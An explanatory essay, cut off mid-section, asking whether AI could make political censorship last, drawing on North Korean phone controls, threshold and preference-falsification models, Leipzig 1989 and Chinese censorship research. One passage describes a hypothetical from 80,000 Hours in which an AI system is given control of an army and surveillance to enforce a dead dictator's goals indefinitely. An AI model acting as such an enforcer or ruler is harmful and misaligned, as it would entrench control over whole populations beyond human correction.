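# Can a machine keep a population silent? Suppressed speech as a means of lasting political control

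## What the question asks

Political censorship is the suppression of speech by people in power, usually to protect that power. For most of its history it has depended on human labour, with censors reading, informers listening, police making arrests, and soldiers backing up the police. Software now does part of this work, and artificial intelligence (AI) could do much more. The question is whether machines could keep a population silent for longer than people have. It concerns political scientists and economists as much as engineers, and it has no settled answer.

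North Korea builds this kind of control into smartphones. In late 2024, Daily NK, a news service based in Seoul, smuggled one out of the country. According to the BBC's *North and South Korea are in an underground war*, the phone replaces South Korean variants of words with their North Korean equivalents when someone types them. *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it changes "oppa", which literally means "big brother" but is also South Korean slang for a boyfriend, to "comrade" and warns the user that the word is only for siblings. It changes "South Korea" to "puppet state". Every five minutes, the phone also saves a screenshot to a file that the user can see but only officials can open. The details vary by model. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *朝鲜智能手机功能日增 仍与全球互联网隔绝*, the Wall Street Journal examined a phone built in 2023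 that replaces "South Korea" with a row of dots and a label meaning "banned word", and the owner can neither switch off the screenshots nor delete them.

Another control restricts which files a device can open. Williams and Schiess, in *Project Reveal*, took apart two earlier North Korean devices and found that the software checks every incoming file for a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The phone signs the photographs its owner takes, and the government signs approved apps and media. The software deletes any file that has neither signature, so a South Korean film on a smuggled memory card never plays. All of these controls need only a word list, a timer and a signature check, none of which requires AI.

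### Why a ruler fears crowds more than grumbling

Rulers are badly outnumbered. The Stimson Center's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (2024) cites estimates that as many as 1 in 20 North Koreans belongs to the surveillance system, from security officers down to the heads of neighbourhood units. These networks can detect when a household starts turning off its lights at a slightly different hour. Even so, the watchers are outnumbered at least nineteen to one, and they have grievances of their own. Discontent does the ruler little harm while it stays private. The same report finds that North Koreans criticise the government in private but almost never challenge its authority openly.

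Discontented people endanger a ruler when they act together. Suppose the police in a town can arrest a hundred people a day. A lone protester will certainly be arrested. If ten thousand people come out, each runs a risk of about one in a hundred, and the next thousand find it easier to join. People differ in how many others they must see protesting before they join, a number that theorists call a threshold. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) distinguishes repression, which stops people from meeting and protesting, from censorship, which stops them from communicating and finding independent information, and so from coordinating. The paper cites research on China in which the censors left much criticism of the government online and targeted posts that might bring people out together.

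Three ideas from social science explain why this works, and a block of flats with a broken boiler is enough to introduce them.

Collective action is people acting together for a shared aim, such as a strike or a protest, where each person's risk falls as more join. Suppose forty tenants want their landlord to mend a broken boiler. He evicts a tenant who withholds her rent alone, but he probably mends the boiler if all forty withhold theirs. Each tenant therefore wants a rent strike to happen but would rather not be the one who starts it.

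Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting in public what one privately wants because of social or official pressure. For example, a tenant who slept in her coat because the building's boiler is broken might tell the landlord's agent that everything is all right. The agent does not find out about the boiler, and a cold neighbour who overhears wrongly concludes that no one else is cold.

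Common knowledge is the condition in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose forty tenants each get a letter under the door saying that the boiler is beyond repair. If someone then reads the letter aloud in the lobby with all forty present, each tenant sees the other thirty-nine hear it, and only then can she start to count on her neighbours. A censor who understands this can let people learn a fact privately and only prevent them from hearing it together.

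Something like this seems to have happened among young North Koreans. Kang Gyuri, who fled by boat in late 2023, told the BBC that almost everyone she knew watched South Korean shows. She and her friends swapped USB sticks and talked about the actors, and even about how developed the South's economy was, though they could not criticise their own government outright. From 2020, new laws raised the penalties, up to execution for distributing foreign media, and she and her friends stopped discussing the shows except with very close friends. They had not forgotten the dramas, but each viewer could now be sure of fewer other viewers. Kang is only one witness, and people who escape a country are probably more disaffected than those who stay, so her account is better evidence for how the change worked than for how many people it affected.

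### Three kinds of silence

Quiet alone does not reveal its cause. At least three different conditions produce it, and they place very different demands on the ruler.

Some people cannot speak, however brave they are. When a phone replaces a word the sender typed, for example, the original word never reaches anyone. Censorship of this kind requires control over the device or the network, and it works only as long as users find no way around it. Two escapees told Williams and Schiess about a small hacking culture, partly among computer science students at Kim Il Sung University, whose members had disabled the control software on their phones.

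Other people could speak but are afraid to. The screenshot program relies on users' guesses about what an official might one day find, and doesn't block anything itself. The threat behind it therefore has to be believable, and keeping it believable takes work. "Youth crackdown squads" patrol the streets, and Kang recalls that they took her phone and checked her messages for South Korean expressions. Corruption weakens the fear, since the Stimson Center finds that people who break the rules can often bribe their way out of serious punishment.

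Some people are silent because they have nothing to say. Kang used to think it was normal for the state to restrict everyone so much, because she assumed people in other countries lived the same way. Someone who believes this has no complaint for a censor to remove or an informer to report. A ruler should want this kind of silence most, because it is the only kind that needs no enforcement.

Silence that comes from having nothing to say is also hard to achieve. The state had to keep out the internet and fence the Chinese border to keep people ignorant, so it still needed enforcement, but at the frontier. This failed in Kang's case, as she got hold of her first South Korean drama at the age of ten. Sokeel Park, whose organisation Liberty in North Korea helps to distribute such material, observes that the government cannot make people forget what they have learned. A ruler can frighten people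 who have seen the dramas, or cut them off from one another, but it may take a generation before people have nothing to say again. People may also have nothing to say because they are content. When the Stimson Center surveyed 100 current residents, some credited surveillance with reducing crime in their neighbourhoods. They may well have meant it, but people who answer questions under such a government have every reason to falsify their preferences, and outsiders, and perhaps the government too, have no good way to tell who is content and who is being careful.

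### Stable and durable

Silence is stable if it returns after a disturbance, such as a scandal, a protest or a failure of the censor. A regime is durable if it lasts a long time, even if a disturbance it has not yet met would end it. A coin on its edge can stand all afternoon if nobody touches the table, but it will not stand up again after a push. How long a silence has lasted therefore does not by itself show whether it is stable.

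A population's silence can last for decades without being stable. East Germany's communist party had ruled for forty years when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989 and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Silence can also be stable under a regime that soon falls for other reasons. Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany after twelve years, with no popular uprising at home, so we can't infer much from its short life about how stable the silence inside it was.

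North Korea is durable, as the Kim family has held power for more than 75 years. There is less evidence on stability, but the history of the country's phones provides some. The first smartphones sold there had no signature check. The state added one around 2012, and Williams and Schiess think this was probably because officials had noticed how useful the phones were for illicit films. In 2014 North Koreans were reaching the internet through an open Wi-Fi hotspot at a foreign embassy. Officials ordered the embassies to shut such hotspots down, and the phones soon lost the ability to use Wi-Fi. It came back in Pyongyang in 2018, on a network that requires an approved device, a special SIM card and a password. Escapees had got past the controls through the USB port, and a handset released in 2019 no longer allowed access to its memory that way. Control therefore returned after each disturbance.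 But the disturbances were small, came one at a time, and left the engineers months or years to respond, so they are weak evidence about a shock that would hit the whole country in a week.

The word "stable" also has another sense. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies it to a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or for ever, which is an extreme form of durability. The two senses overlap over such a long period, because a regime that lasted for millennia would face nearly every sort of disturbance and could not survive them all by luck.

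### Instrument, enforcer, ruler

"Control by machine" covers three arrangements. AI can be an instrument that assists human officials, who still decide and act. It can be an enforcer that replaces those officials but takes orders from a human. Or it can be a ruler that gives the orders itself and that no human can overrule.

Machines are already instruments of political control in many countries. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, written with Steve Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, Joshi (2026) describes security agents who use AI to search private messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than they could by hand. The cost of running advanced models is falling, so poorer governments can afford them too. The essay also gives counterexamples from Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts turned anger at nepotism into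 movements that forced their leaders from office. Those protesters could organise on their phones, but phones in North Korea delete unsigned files.

North Korea itself is an example of the machine as instrument, though a less advanced one than its phones suggest. Infobae's *Cómo es el uso de teléfonos inteligentes bajo la dictadura* (2026), a Washington Post report in Spanish, gives more than 6.35 million phone subscriptions among some 26 million people, but it is unclear how many are for smartphones. A former North Korean soldier guesses, in the Lianhe Zaobao article, that about a tenth of the population has one. If he is right, and each of those phones takes a screenshot every five minutes during two hours of daily use, they store over 60 million images a day. Officials can check a few of these by stopping people in the street. AI that could read the images would let them check them all.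 The data for such monitoring is accumulating. Daily NK's *N. Korean smartphone app evolved from simple ID tool* describes a hidden app that ties each user and device to a permanent ten-digit number, which other services, such as payment apps, then require. But the Stimson Center doubts that the state can yet make full use of what it collects, expects digital surveillance to add to the human networks rather than replace them, and notes that many rural areas lack the electricity to run cameras.

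The machine as enforcer also exists in part. In China, thousands of party and police workers once censored the internet largely by hand. Karpa and colleagues report that by 2021 learning algorithms had begun to assist these workers and in some cases to replace them. The North Korean phone swaps words and deletes files without an official present. Machines have replaced people most in handling text and files, while people still make arrests and guard the prisons.

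No machine has ever governed a country, so the case for or against the durability of such a government has to rest on argument and on analogy with human regimes. 80,000 Hours describes one way it could come about. A dictator directs an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death, gives it control of the army, the surveillance system and the state's cyber weapons, and relies on error correction to keep those goals from drifting. The result would be a lock-in, in which institutions or values can no longer change for a very long time. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, but it calls its calculation highly simplified, and the estimate is not specific to rule by a machine.

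### Two opposed expectations

On one view, machines would make silence last because they remove the human weak points of repression. Guards take bribes, soldiers refuse to shoot neighbours they recognise in a crowd, and generals plot. Dictators die, and their successors sometimes loosen the system or lose control of it. North Korea already seems to be using machines to curb bribery. The Stimson Center reports that the state is turning surveillance on its own security services, and cameras can't be bribed. 80,000 Hours takes the reasoning much further: autonomous weapons could let one person control an entire army, surveillance could make resistance impossible to organise, and an AI system could outlive the dictator who set it up. The argument depends heavily on the premise that regimes fall mainly because the people inside them waver, sell out or die. If that is true, a regime that needed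 fewer such people ought to last longer.

The opposite view starts from the harm that silence does to whoever imposes it. Karpa and colleagues point out that a central government that censors everything comes to depend for news of its own country on provincial officials and security services, who can use that dependence to advance their own agendas. Replacing the officials with software might remove the agendas, but it would not make the public more candid. A system that learned from what people say in public would be learning from people like the tenant who told the agent that her flat was warm. A defender of automation can reply, with some justification, that the state may watch what people do instead of listening to what they say. Peter Ward of the Sejong Institute, a research body in Seoul, says in the Infobae report that electronic payments are giving North Korea control over prices,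 currency and taxation that it has wanted since the 1990s. But payment records show what people bought. It is much less clear that they can show what the same people would do if their neighbours began to protest, because many would not know themselves until they saw how many others had joined.

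## How silence keeps people from acting together

An observer could know exactly how many protesters each person needs to see before joining and still easily misjudge what the whole population would do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He studied choices between two options, such as whether to strike or whether to walk out of a dull lecture, where the costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each option. His main example is a riot, where each rioter's chance of arrest falls as the riot grows.

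Granovetter expresses a person's threshold as a share of the group. It is the point where the person sees the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. A few people, whom Granovetter calls instigators, have a threshold of zero and will riot alone. A respectable citizen with a lot to lose might have a threshold of 80 or 90 per cent. Someone who would never join has a threshold of 100 per cent.

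### One person in a hundred

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds have ninety-nine people in common. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone madman among decent citizens in the second. Both reports would be wrong about the people in the square.

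The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below x, and let r(t) be the share rioting at time t. Everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) will be rioting one period later, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The riot stops growing when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r, because too few people are then rioting to bring in anyone else.

Granovetter also tried a more natural crowd, with thresholds in a bell curve around an average of 25. He kept the average fixed and varied only the standard deviation, or how widely the thresholds spread. The riot stalled at roughly six people or fewer when the standard deviation was below about 12.2, but nearly everyone joined when it was just above that. A ruler who knew exactly how willing the average citizen was to protest could therefore still be wrong about whether a protest would spread.

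Whether a crowd riots also depends on chance. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 per cent of those crowds will contain no instigator, so nobody will riot. Another 14 per cent will contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent, so the instigator will riot alone. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with one person at each threshold. A ruler who has seen several gatherings end quietly has learned little about the next one. If each gathering has a one in ten chance of becoming a large riot, the chance of getting through ten of them without one is only about 35 per cent. That gives him a reason to ban even meetings that look harmless.

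One of Granovetter's results is more comforting for rulers. He ran computer simulations in which people gave more weight to what their friends did than to what strangers did. In the crowd where all 100 had rioted, usually only one person now did so under most of the settings he tried. In the crowd where only one had rioted, the number rarely rose above five or ten. These are only two artificial crowds, but in them the influence of friends prevented a large riot much more readily than it caused one.

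### Where thresholds come from

Granovetter took thresholds as given. Timur Kuran, the economist who coined the term preference falsification, explained how thresholds could arise from the gap between what people want and what they admit to wanting. In the model in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989), each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. Reputation and integrity both affect the choice. Reputation brings rewards and punishments for taking a side, which depend on how many others take it. Integrity matters because people suffer when they profess something they do not believe. Nobody in the model chooses a side to change who governs, because one person's influence on that is negligible.

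Write x for a person's private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and S for the share of people he expects to support the opposition openly. He sides with the opposition when

O(S) + N(x) > G(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here O and G are the reputational benefits of siding with the opposition and with the government, and each grows with the number of people on that side. N is the benefit of being honest, which grows as a person's public statement gets closer to his private belief. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with weaker and weaker private objections to the government switch to the opposition. A person's threshold is the value of S at which he switches.

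A ruler's tools act on different terms in the formula. Police and patronage change the rewards and punishments, O and G. Propaganda is meant to change x, what people privately want. Censorship can change S, which is only an expectation about other people, without changing any of these.

A society of ten people illustrates Kuran's argument. Suppose each person has a threshold, the percentage of the population that must openly oppose the government before he or she will join, and that the thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person at 0 opposes the government openly, which makes 10 per cent, and nobody else will join at that level. Then one of the two people at 20 sees her brother sacked unfairly, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins, which makes 20 per cent. That brings in the other person at 20, which makes 30 per cent, and each new opponent brings in the next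 until nine of the ten are in open opposition, although only one person has become angrier.

Kuran concluded that silence can hold even when most people privately oppose the regime, because each of them is waiting for others to speak out. He also concluded that the collapse of this silence is hard for both the opposition and the government to foresee, because people are hiding the information that would reveal it. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he applied these ideas to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and argued that people who hid their dislike of the system misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

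He gives historical examples of revolutions that surprised both rulers and revolutionaries. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, and he fled sixteen months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa ran out. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, doubted that his own generation would live to see a revolution in Russia. Two days before the monarchy fell, the Tsarina dismissed the strikers in the capital as hooligans who would probably have stayed at home in colder weather.

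These cases show that a regime can look secure shortly before it falls, but they can't show how often this happens. Kuran chose revolutions that nobody had anticipated, and compared himself to a medical researcher studying why apparently healthy people die of heart attacks. To find out how often regimes that look secure fall, we would also need to count the times an intelligence agency called a country stable and it stayed stable. *The Logic of Revolutions* (Kuran and Romero, 2019) still describes revolutions as typically unforeseeable, however easy they are to explain afterwards.

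Kuran observes that new revolutionary governments invariably repress and indoctrinate the population, including people who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggests that the leaders remember how quickly support for the last government collapsed and fear that a movement against their own would be just as hard to stop.

### Why it matters who else heard

In Granovetter's square, people join one after another, and each can see who has already joined. Often, though, nobody wants to go first, and people have to decide based on what they expect others to do. The game theorist Michael Chwe built his account of public ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001) around this problem. A public event, like the reading of the letter aloud in the lobby, creates common knowledge, which can determine whether people act even when nobody learns anything new about the government.

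Suppose four tenants, Ana, Boris, Clara and Dan, live around a courtyard in that order. All four are willing to withhold rent, but each will do so only if certain that at least three of the four will, because a failed strike means eviction. Each tenant talks only to the neighbours on either side, so Ana knows that Boris and Dan are willing but doesn't know about Clara, who lives opposite.

Ana knows of three willing tenants, counting herself, and three is enough for a strike. But she can't count on Boris to join, because for all she knows, Clara is unwilling. If so, Boris would know it, since he lives next to Clara. He doesn't know whether Dan is willing, so he would be sure of only two willing tenants and would pay his rent. Ana can't count on Dan for the same reason, so she pays her rent. The other three reason the same way, and no one strikes even though all four want to.

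Now suppose Ana, Boris and Clara meet on the stairs and talk together, while Dan talks only to Clara. The number of pairs who talk is still four. But three tenants now know that all three are willing, and each knows that the others know it, so they can strike.

A private message leaves everyone who receives it in Ana's first position, however many people receive it. A speech in a crowded square, or a broadcast that everyone knows everyone watches, puts them on the stairs together. This helps to explain why a government might measure public opinion accurately and then keep the results secret. *Now out of Never* cites an official opinion bulletin in communist Czechoslovakia that reminded researchers in every issue that its contents were not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Czechs and Slovaks would have learned from a published poll what everyone else thought of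 the government, and they would have known that everyone else had seen it too.

Tenants in a building of forty households could, for example, get around this problem by giving signed pledges to someone they trust, to be opened only if thirty households have signed. Nobody would then be exposed as the only signatory. But a trustworthy holder is hard to find in a country full of informers, and a ruler would have good reason to ban such a scheme before any pledges were published.

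### Adding a censor

The following model adds a censor to Granovetter's equation. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and comes from no published study.

Suppose a share c of the population always protests, whatever anyone else does. The rest have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. The censor hides a share q of all acts of protest, chosen at random. If a share r of the population is protesting, everyone else sees only (1 − q)r. Because thresholds are evenly spread, that is also the fraction of the remaining people who will now join. So

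r(t + 1) = c + (1 − c)(1 − q) r(t),

and participation settles at

r = c / (1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)).

With 5 per cent of people always protesting (c = 0.05), the results are as follows.

| Share of protest the censor hides | Share of the population that ends up protesting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | about 34% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 5.5% |

A censor who hides only one act of protest in ten can still keep about two-thirds of the population at home. When the censor hides an act, the person who would have joined after seeing it stays home, and so do the people who would have joined after seeing that person, and so on.

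Beyond a certain point, hiding more protest does little to reduce participation. Raising the share hidden from 50 to 90 per cent lowers participation by four percentage points, and raising it from 90 to 99 per cent lowers participation by less than half a point. The people who still take part would protest whatever they saw, so stopping them is a matter for the police rather than the censor. If human censors already hide half of what matters, a machine that hides nearly everything would gain the ruler little in this respect. It would help him more by being cheaper or failing less often.

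The main danger to the ruler here is that the censor fails. If a censor that was hiding 90 per cent of protest stops hiding any, participation rises from 5.5 per cent towards 100 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind about the government. Participation passes one half after 13 rounds and nine-tenths after 44. A round might be a week if people march weekly, or an hour if they are watching each other online. If the censor recovers when half the population is protesting, participation falls back below 6 per cent within two rounds, because people who can no longer see a crowd go home. This silence is stable in the sense defined earlier, provided that someone repairs the censor.

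That result depends on the even spread of thresholds. If thresholds instead follow Granovetter's bell curve, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, nearly all 100 people join when there is no censor. A censor who hides 30 per cent of acts stalls the riot at about five people. Small disturbances do not change this, but if a shock brings out more than about twenty people, the rest follow despite the censor. Repairing a broken censor would not help by then, because people would still see about 70 rioters, enough to pass nearly everyone's threshold.

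Nobody knows which case is closer to a real country. North Korea restored its controls over phones after each of the small breaches described earlier, but we would expect that in either case.

### What these models leave out

In the models, people weigh the risk of arrest when they decide whether to join, but the police never arrest anyone. Real police can thin out a crowd before others see it, but they can also provoke one. Granovetter notes that the arrival of a large force makes joining riskier for most people but may make it more attractive to some, depending on their ideology.

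The model with a censor also leaves out leaders. Kuran describes leaders as people with an exceptional ability to detect a regime's weakness and help expose it. A leader who understood thresholds would try to hold the first protest where many people with low thresholds would see it, because it would have much more effect there than at a random time and place.

Most people also watch their friends more closely than the population at large. Granovetter gives the example of someone with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. He stays out. But if he has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and each friend counts twice as much as a stranger, he perceives the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. A censor who watches only public posts could miss this influence. Talk among friends can also work in the ruler's favour, since someone who discovers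 that his friends are content will expect a smaller protest.

The models treat private attitudes as fixed, which is their most serious omission when a regime lasts for generations. Kuran argued elsewhere, in work he cites in *Now out of Never*, that when people hide their preferences they distort public discussion, and that this distortion gradually changes what people privately want. If he is right, the hidden opposition may shrink as the silence goes on. If censorship failed after two years, all of that opposition would come into the open, but after sixty years many people might have no complaint left to voice. Grievances can also build up under silence, and we can't tell from the models which effect is larger.

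### Leipzig in 1989

The best-known test case is the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany. Monday-evening prayers for peace at the church of St Nicholas had become a meeting point for critics of the government, and in September 1989 people began to march from there. By the usual rough estimates, turnout grew from several thousand in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand by early November.

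The political scientist Susanne Lohmann analysed the demonstrations as signals in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994). Marching takes time and carries risk, so people who march reveal that they are seriously dissatisfied, and everyone else learns from how many turn out. Ordinary citizens reveal more by marching than known dissidents do, because people expect dissidents to march anyway. Slee's *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) explains that Lohmann and Kuran both started from the premise that people in an authoritarian state know little about one another's beliefs or about the state itself. The first protesters supply some of the missing information, which leads others to act and reveal more.

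Leipzig fits this account well. The crowd grew week by week. The time and place were fixed, so people could take part without contacting an organiser, and anyone could judge the march's size from its edge before deciding whether to join. East German newspapers could describe the marchers as a few troublemakers, but not convincingly to people who had watched tens of thousands walk past. Most East Germans could also receive West German television, which gave the protests an audience far beyond the city.

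The protests may also have grown because many people were reacting to the same events, a difficulty Granovetter anticipated. He borrowed an example from Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology. People in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain are mostly responding to the rain, though someone watching from a window might think they were copying each other. In the autumn of 1989, several events could have affected East Germans in the same way. Thousands were leaving the country through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria to them in September. The Soviet Union was no longer willing to rescue its allies with troops. And on 9 October the security forces in Leipzig let the march go ahead, so everyone could see that the next one would be safer. Any of these would have brought more people out even if nobody had paid attention to their neighbours.

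The cascade account still seems to help explain why Leipzig, with its regular public gathering, moved ahead of most other cities. News from Hungary and Moscow does not explain this by itself, because it reached the whole country. But the decision not to shoot makes it hard to infer thresholds from turnout. Protesting became less dangerous, so part of the growth after 9 October came from lower thresholds, and no one can say how large a part.

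Turnout figures also can't distinguish between two versions of the theory, because both predict growing marches. People may join a large crowd because it is safer, as in Granovetter's riot, or because they learn something from its size about their fellow citizens and the government, as Lohmann proposed. The difference affects what a government could do about the marches. If people came for safety, scattering the crowd could make each of them feel exposed again. If they came because of what they had learned, they would still know it after the police had cleared the streets and the government had restored censorship.

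### Whether the theory can be tested

A person's threshold is a disposition to act in a situation that may never arise, so nobody can observe it directly beforehand. Granovetter admits this and compares thresholds to demand curves in economics, which describe what people would buy at prices no shop has charged. The comparison only partly holds, because economists can watch prices change every day, while a given dictatorship seldom faces a mass uprising.

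Researchers can do better when people adopt something openly and at known dates. Granovetter reports a study by David Dozier of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, and used the results to predict how many women would adopt birth control in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Granovetter cautions that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period Dozier was predicting. An equivalent study is hard to imagine in a police state, where the researcher would be asking people under what circumstances they would rebel.

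This leaves the theory open to the complaint that it can explain any outcome after the fact. If a protest spreads, the thresholds must have been closely spaced, and if it dies out, there must have been a gap. Slee compares this to two identical sparks, one of which goes out while the other starts a prairie fire. The model explains how that can happen, but it can't identify the dangerous spark in advance. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book on the subject, complained that the historical chapters make little use of the formal model, and wished they included numerical examples. Computer simulation requires more precision. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* used it in 2019 to test Kuran's explanation of why cascades are possible but rare, and had to specify a more elaborate version of the theory to do so.

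Kuran makes one testable prediction, that revolutions will continue to take the world by surprise. It would count against him if analysts correctly predicted the timing of a series of revolutions. But the prediction is of little use in judging a single quiet country, because his theory allows that the silence there may hide a majority who long for change or may hide nothing.

The extreme sensitivity of Granovetter's crowds may also come partly from his assumption that people obey their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to the make-up of the group, and so more predictable. In the altered crowd of 100, nobody has a threshold low enough to join a lone rioter, but if someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally joins one anyway, the riot can spread. Real people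 are surely at least that erratic, so a ruler who knew the distribution of thresholds might be able to forecast unrest better than Kuran's argument suggests. Macy and Evtushenko also examined conditions in which collective action succeeds even though the group has little interest in it, so observers can overestimate hidden opposition after an uprising as well as underestimate it before one.

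## What censorship has achieved, and when it has backfired

If suppressing speech works by hiding from people how many others would act, a ruler can let them complain and delete only what might lead them to act together. China is the best place to check whether censors behave this way, because for years its censors removed many unwelcome posts only after publication. Researchers who copied posts quickly enough could check later which ones had been deleted.

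### What Chinese censors delete

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the political scientists King, Pan and Roberts studied censorship on 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software copied posts, then revisited each one to see whether it had been removed. It was faster than the censors, who read posts by hand and usually took up to a day to remove them. The researchers picked 85 topics in advance, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game. They gathered about 3.7 million posts and analysed a random sample of about 127,000.

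Censors deleted about 13 per cent of posts overall. The researchers had graded the topics by political sensitivity, but the grades predicted deletion poorly. Censors removed 24 per cent of posts on the most sensitive topics, compared with 17 per cent on moderately sensitive topics and 16 per cent on the least sensitive.

Offline events were a much better guide. Online discussion tends to come in bursts, and King and colleagues found 87 and traced each to a recent event. They counted an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or a crowd gathering offline, concerned someone who had organised such action before, or stirred nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests in the past. The remaining events were government policies, other news, pornography, and criticism of the censors. Two people who knew Chinese politics applied these rules independently and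 agreed on 86 of the 87 events.

The researchers then calculated what they call censorship magnitude:

censorship magnitude = % of posts deleted during a burst − % deleted on the same topic outside bursts.

Subtracting a topic's ordinary level of deletion leaves a difference that reflects the event. That difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news.

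Whether a post on a given topic praised or attacked the government made no measurable difference to its chance of being deleted. Censors deleted about 80 per cent of posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in the city of Fuzhou by a man angry about the demolition of housing, but only about 10 per cent of posts about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. They left up a post that said the officials of Yulin all had mistresses and called the city government shameless, but soon removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the state's efforts to protect people whose homes it demolished. They even deleted posts spreading a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it had sent crowds in Zhejiang province rushing to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

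The theory of thresholds explains why a censor would delete praise. A post that applauds the police for ending a riot also lets readers know that there was a riot. Deleting everything about an event is also easier than judging each post by its likely effect, because thousands of censors at hundreds of companies can agree far more easily on whether a post is about the riots in Zengcheng than on whether it might start a protest.

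The study could not detect what people were too afraid to write, or posts that websites blocked before publication. It also left out short-message services such as Weibo. King and colleagues acknowledge that the discussions they missed may be the ones the government cares about most.

King, Pan and Roberts dealt with part of this problem by writing posts themselves. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), they opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 original posts between April and July 2013. Some posts were about current events with collective action potential, such as a land dispute in which villagers took the local Party secretary captive. Others were about government policies then in the news. Each account posted once about an event and once about a policy, and a random draw decided which post would support the government and which would criticise it.

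Because the researchers randomly assigned who posted what, they could attribute differences in deletion to the content. Writing about an event with collective action potential raised the probability of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or criticised the government again made no clear difference.

The experiment also revealed how much the earlier study had missed. Two-thirds of the sites held at least some posts for review before publishing them. They held 40 per cent of the researchers' posts, and 63 per cent of those never appeared, so about a quarter of everything the researchers submitted disappeared before an outsider could see it. But the review relied on crude keyword matching and accounted for almost none of the extra censorship of posts about protest, which was the work of human readers.

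### How much criticism the censors tolerate

The evidence that Chinese censors tolerate criticism is weaker than the evidence that they target collective action. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study appeared during state campaigns inviting the public to criticise proposed policies. The government may leave up criticism it has invited but delete other criticism, so a sample that mixes the two could make it look more tolerant than it is. Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalysed the data, studied censorship directives, and concluded that the evidence justified only a more conservative version of the original thesis.

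The 2014 experiment partly answers them. Its policy topics included a stock market crash and the investigation of a vice-governor of Sichuan province, and the state is unlikely to have been consulting anyone about those. But the researchers' assistants imitated posts already in circulation, so we learn little from the experiment about criticism that hardly anyone dares to write.

There is also evidence that whether criticism is censored depends on its target. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals. They were inclined to tolerate complaints about the government's performance, such as poor public services, and to block challenges to the Party's right to lead. They were far more likely to block criticism that combined the two than complaints about performance alone. The sample was small, and editors may act differently at work than in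 a survey. King and colleagues had also found posts still online that blamed one-party rule for China's problems and mentioned the Tiananmen Square massacre, so if censors do make this distinction, they did not enforce it consistently in 2011.

What survives, I think it is fair to say of the thesis, is the gap between ordinary complaint and anything connected with a crowd.

 Both sets of data are also old, from 2011 and 2013, and rules about criticism can change faster than a government's fear of crowds.

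None of these studies measures whether deleting posts prevented a protest. King and colleagues inferred the government's goals from what its censors removed, but that doesn't show whether the government achieved them. They cite an estimate by the sociologist Sun Liping that China had 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010, so censorship clearly did not stop people from protesting. It may have stopped local protests from joining up, but a list of deleted posts is not enough to determine whether it did.

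### Fear, friction and flooding

Deletion is only one of a censor's methods. Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. She set out this scheme in her dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014), and summarised it for a commission of the US Congress in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts, 2017).

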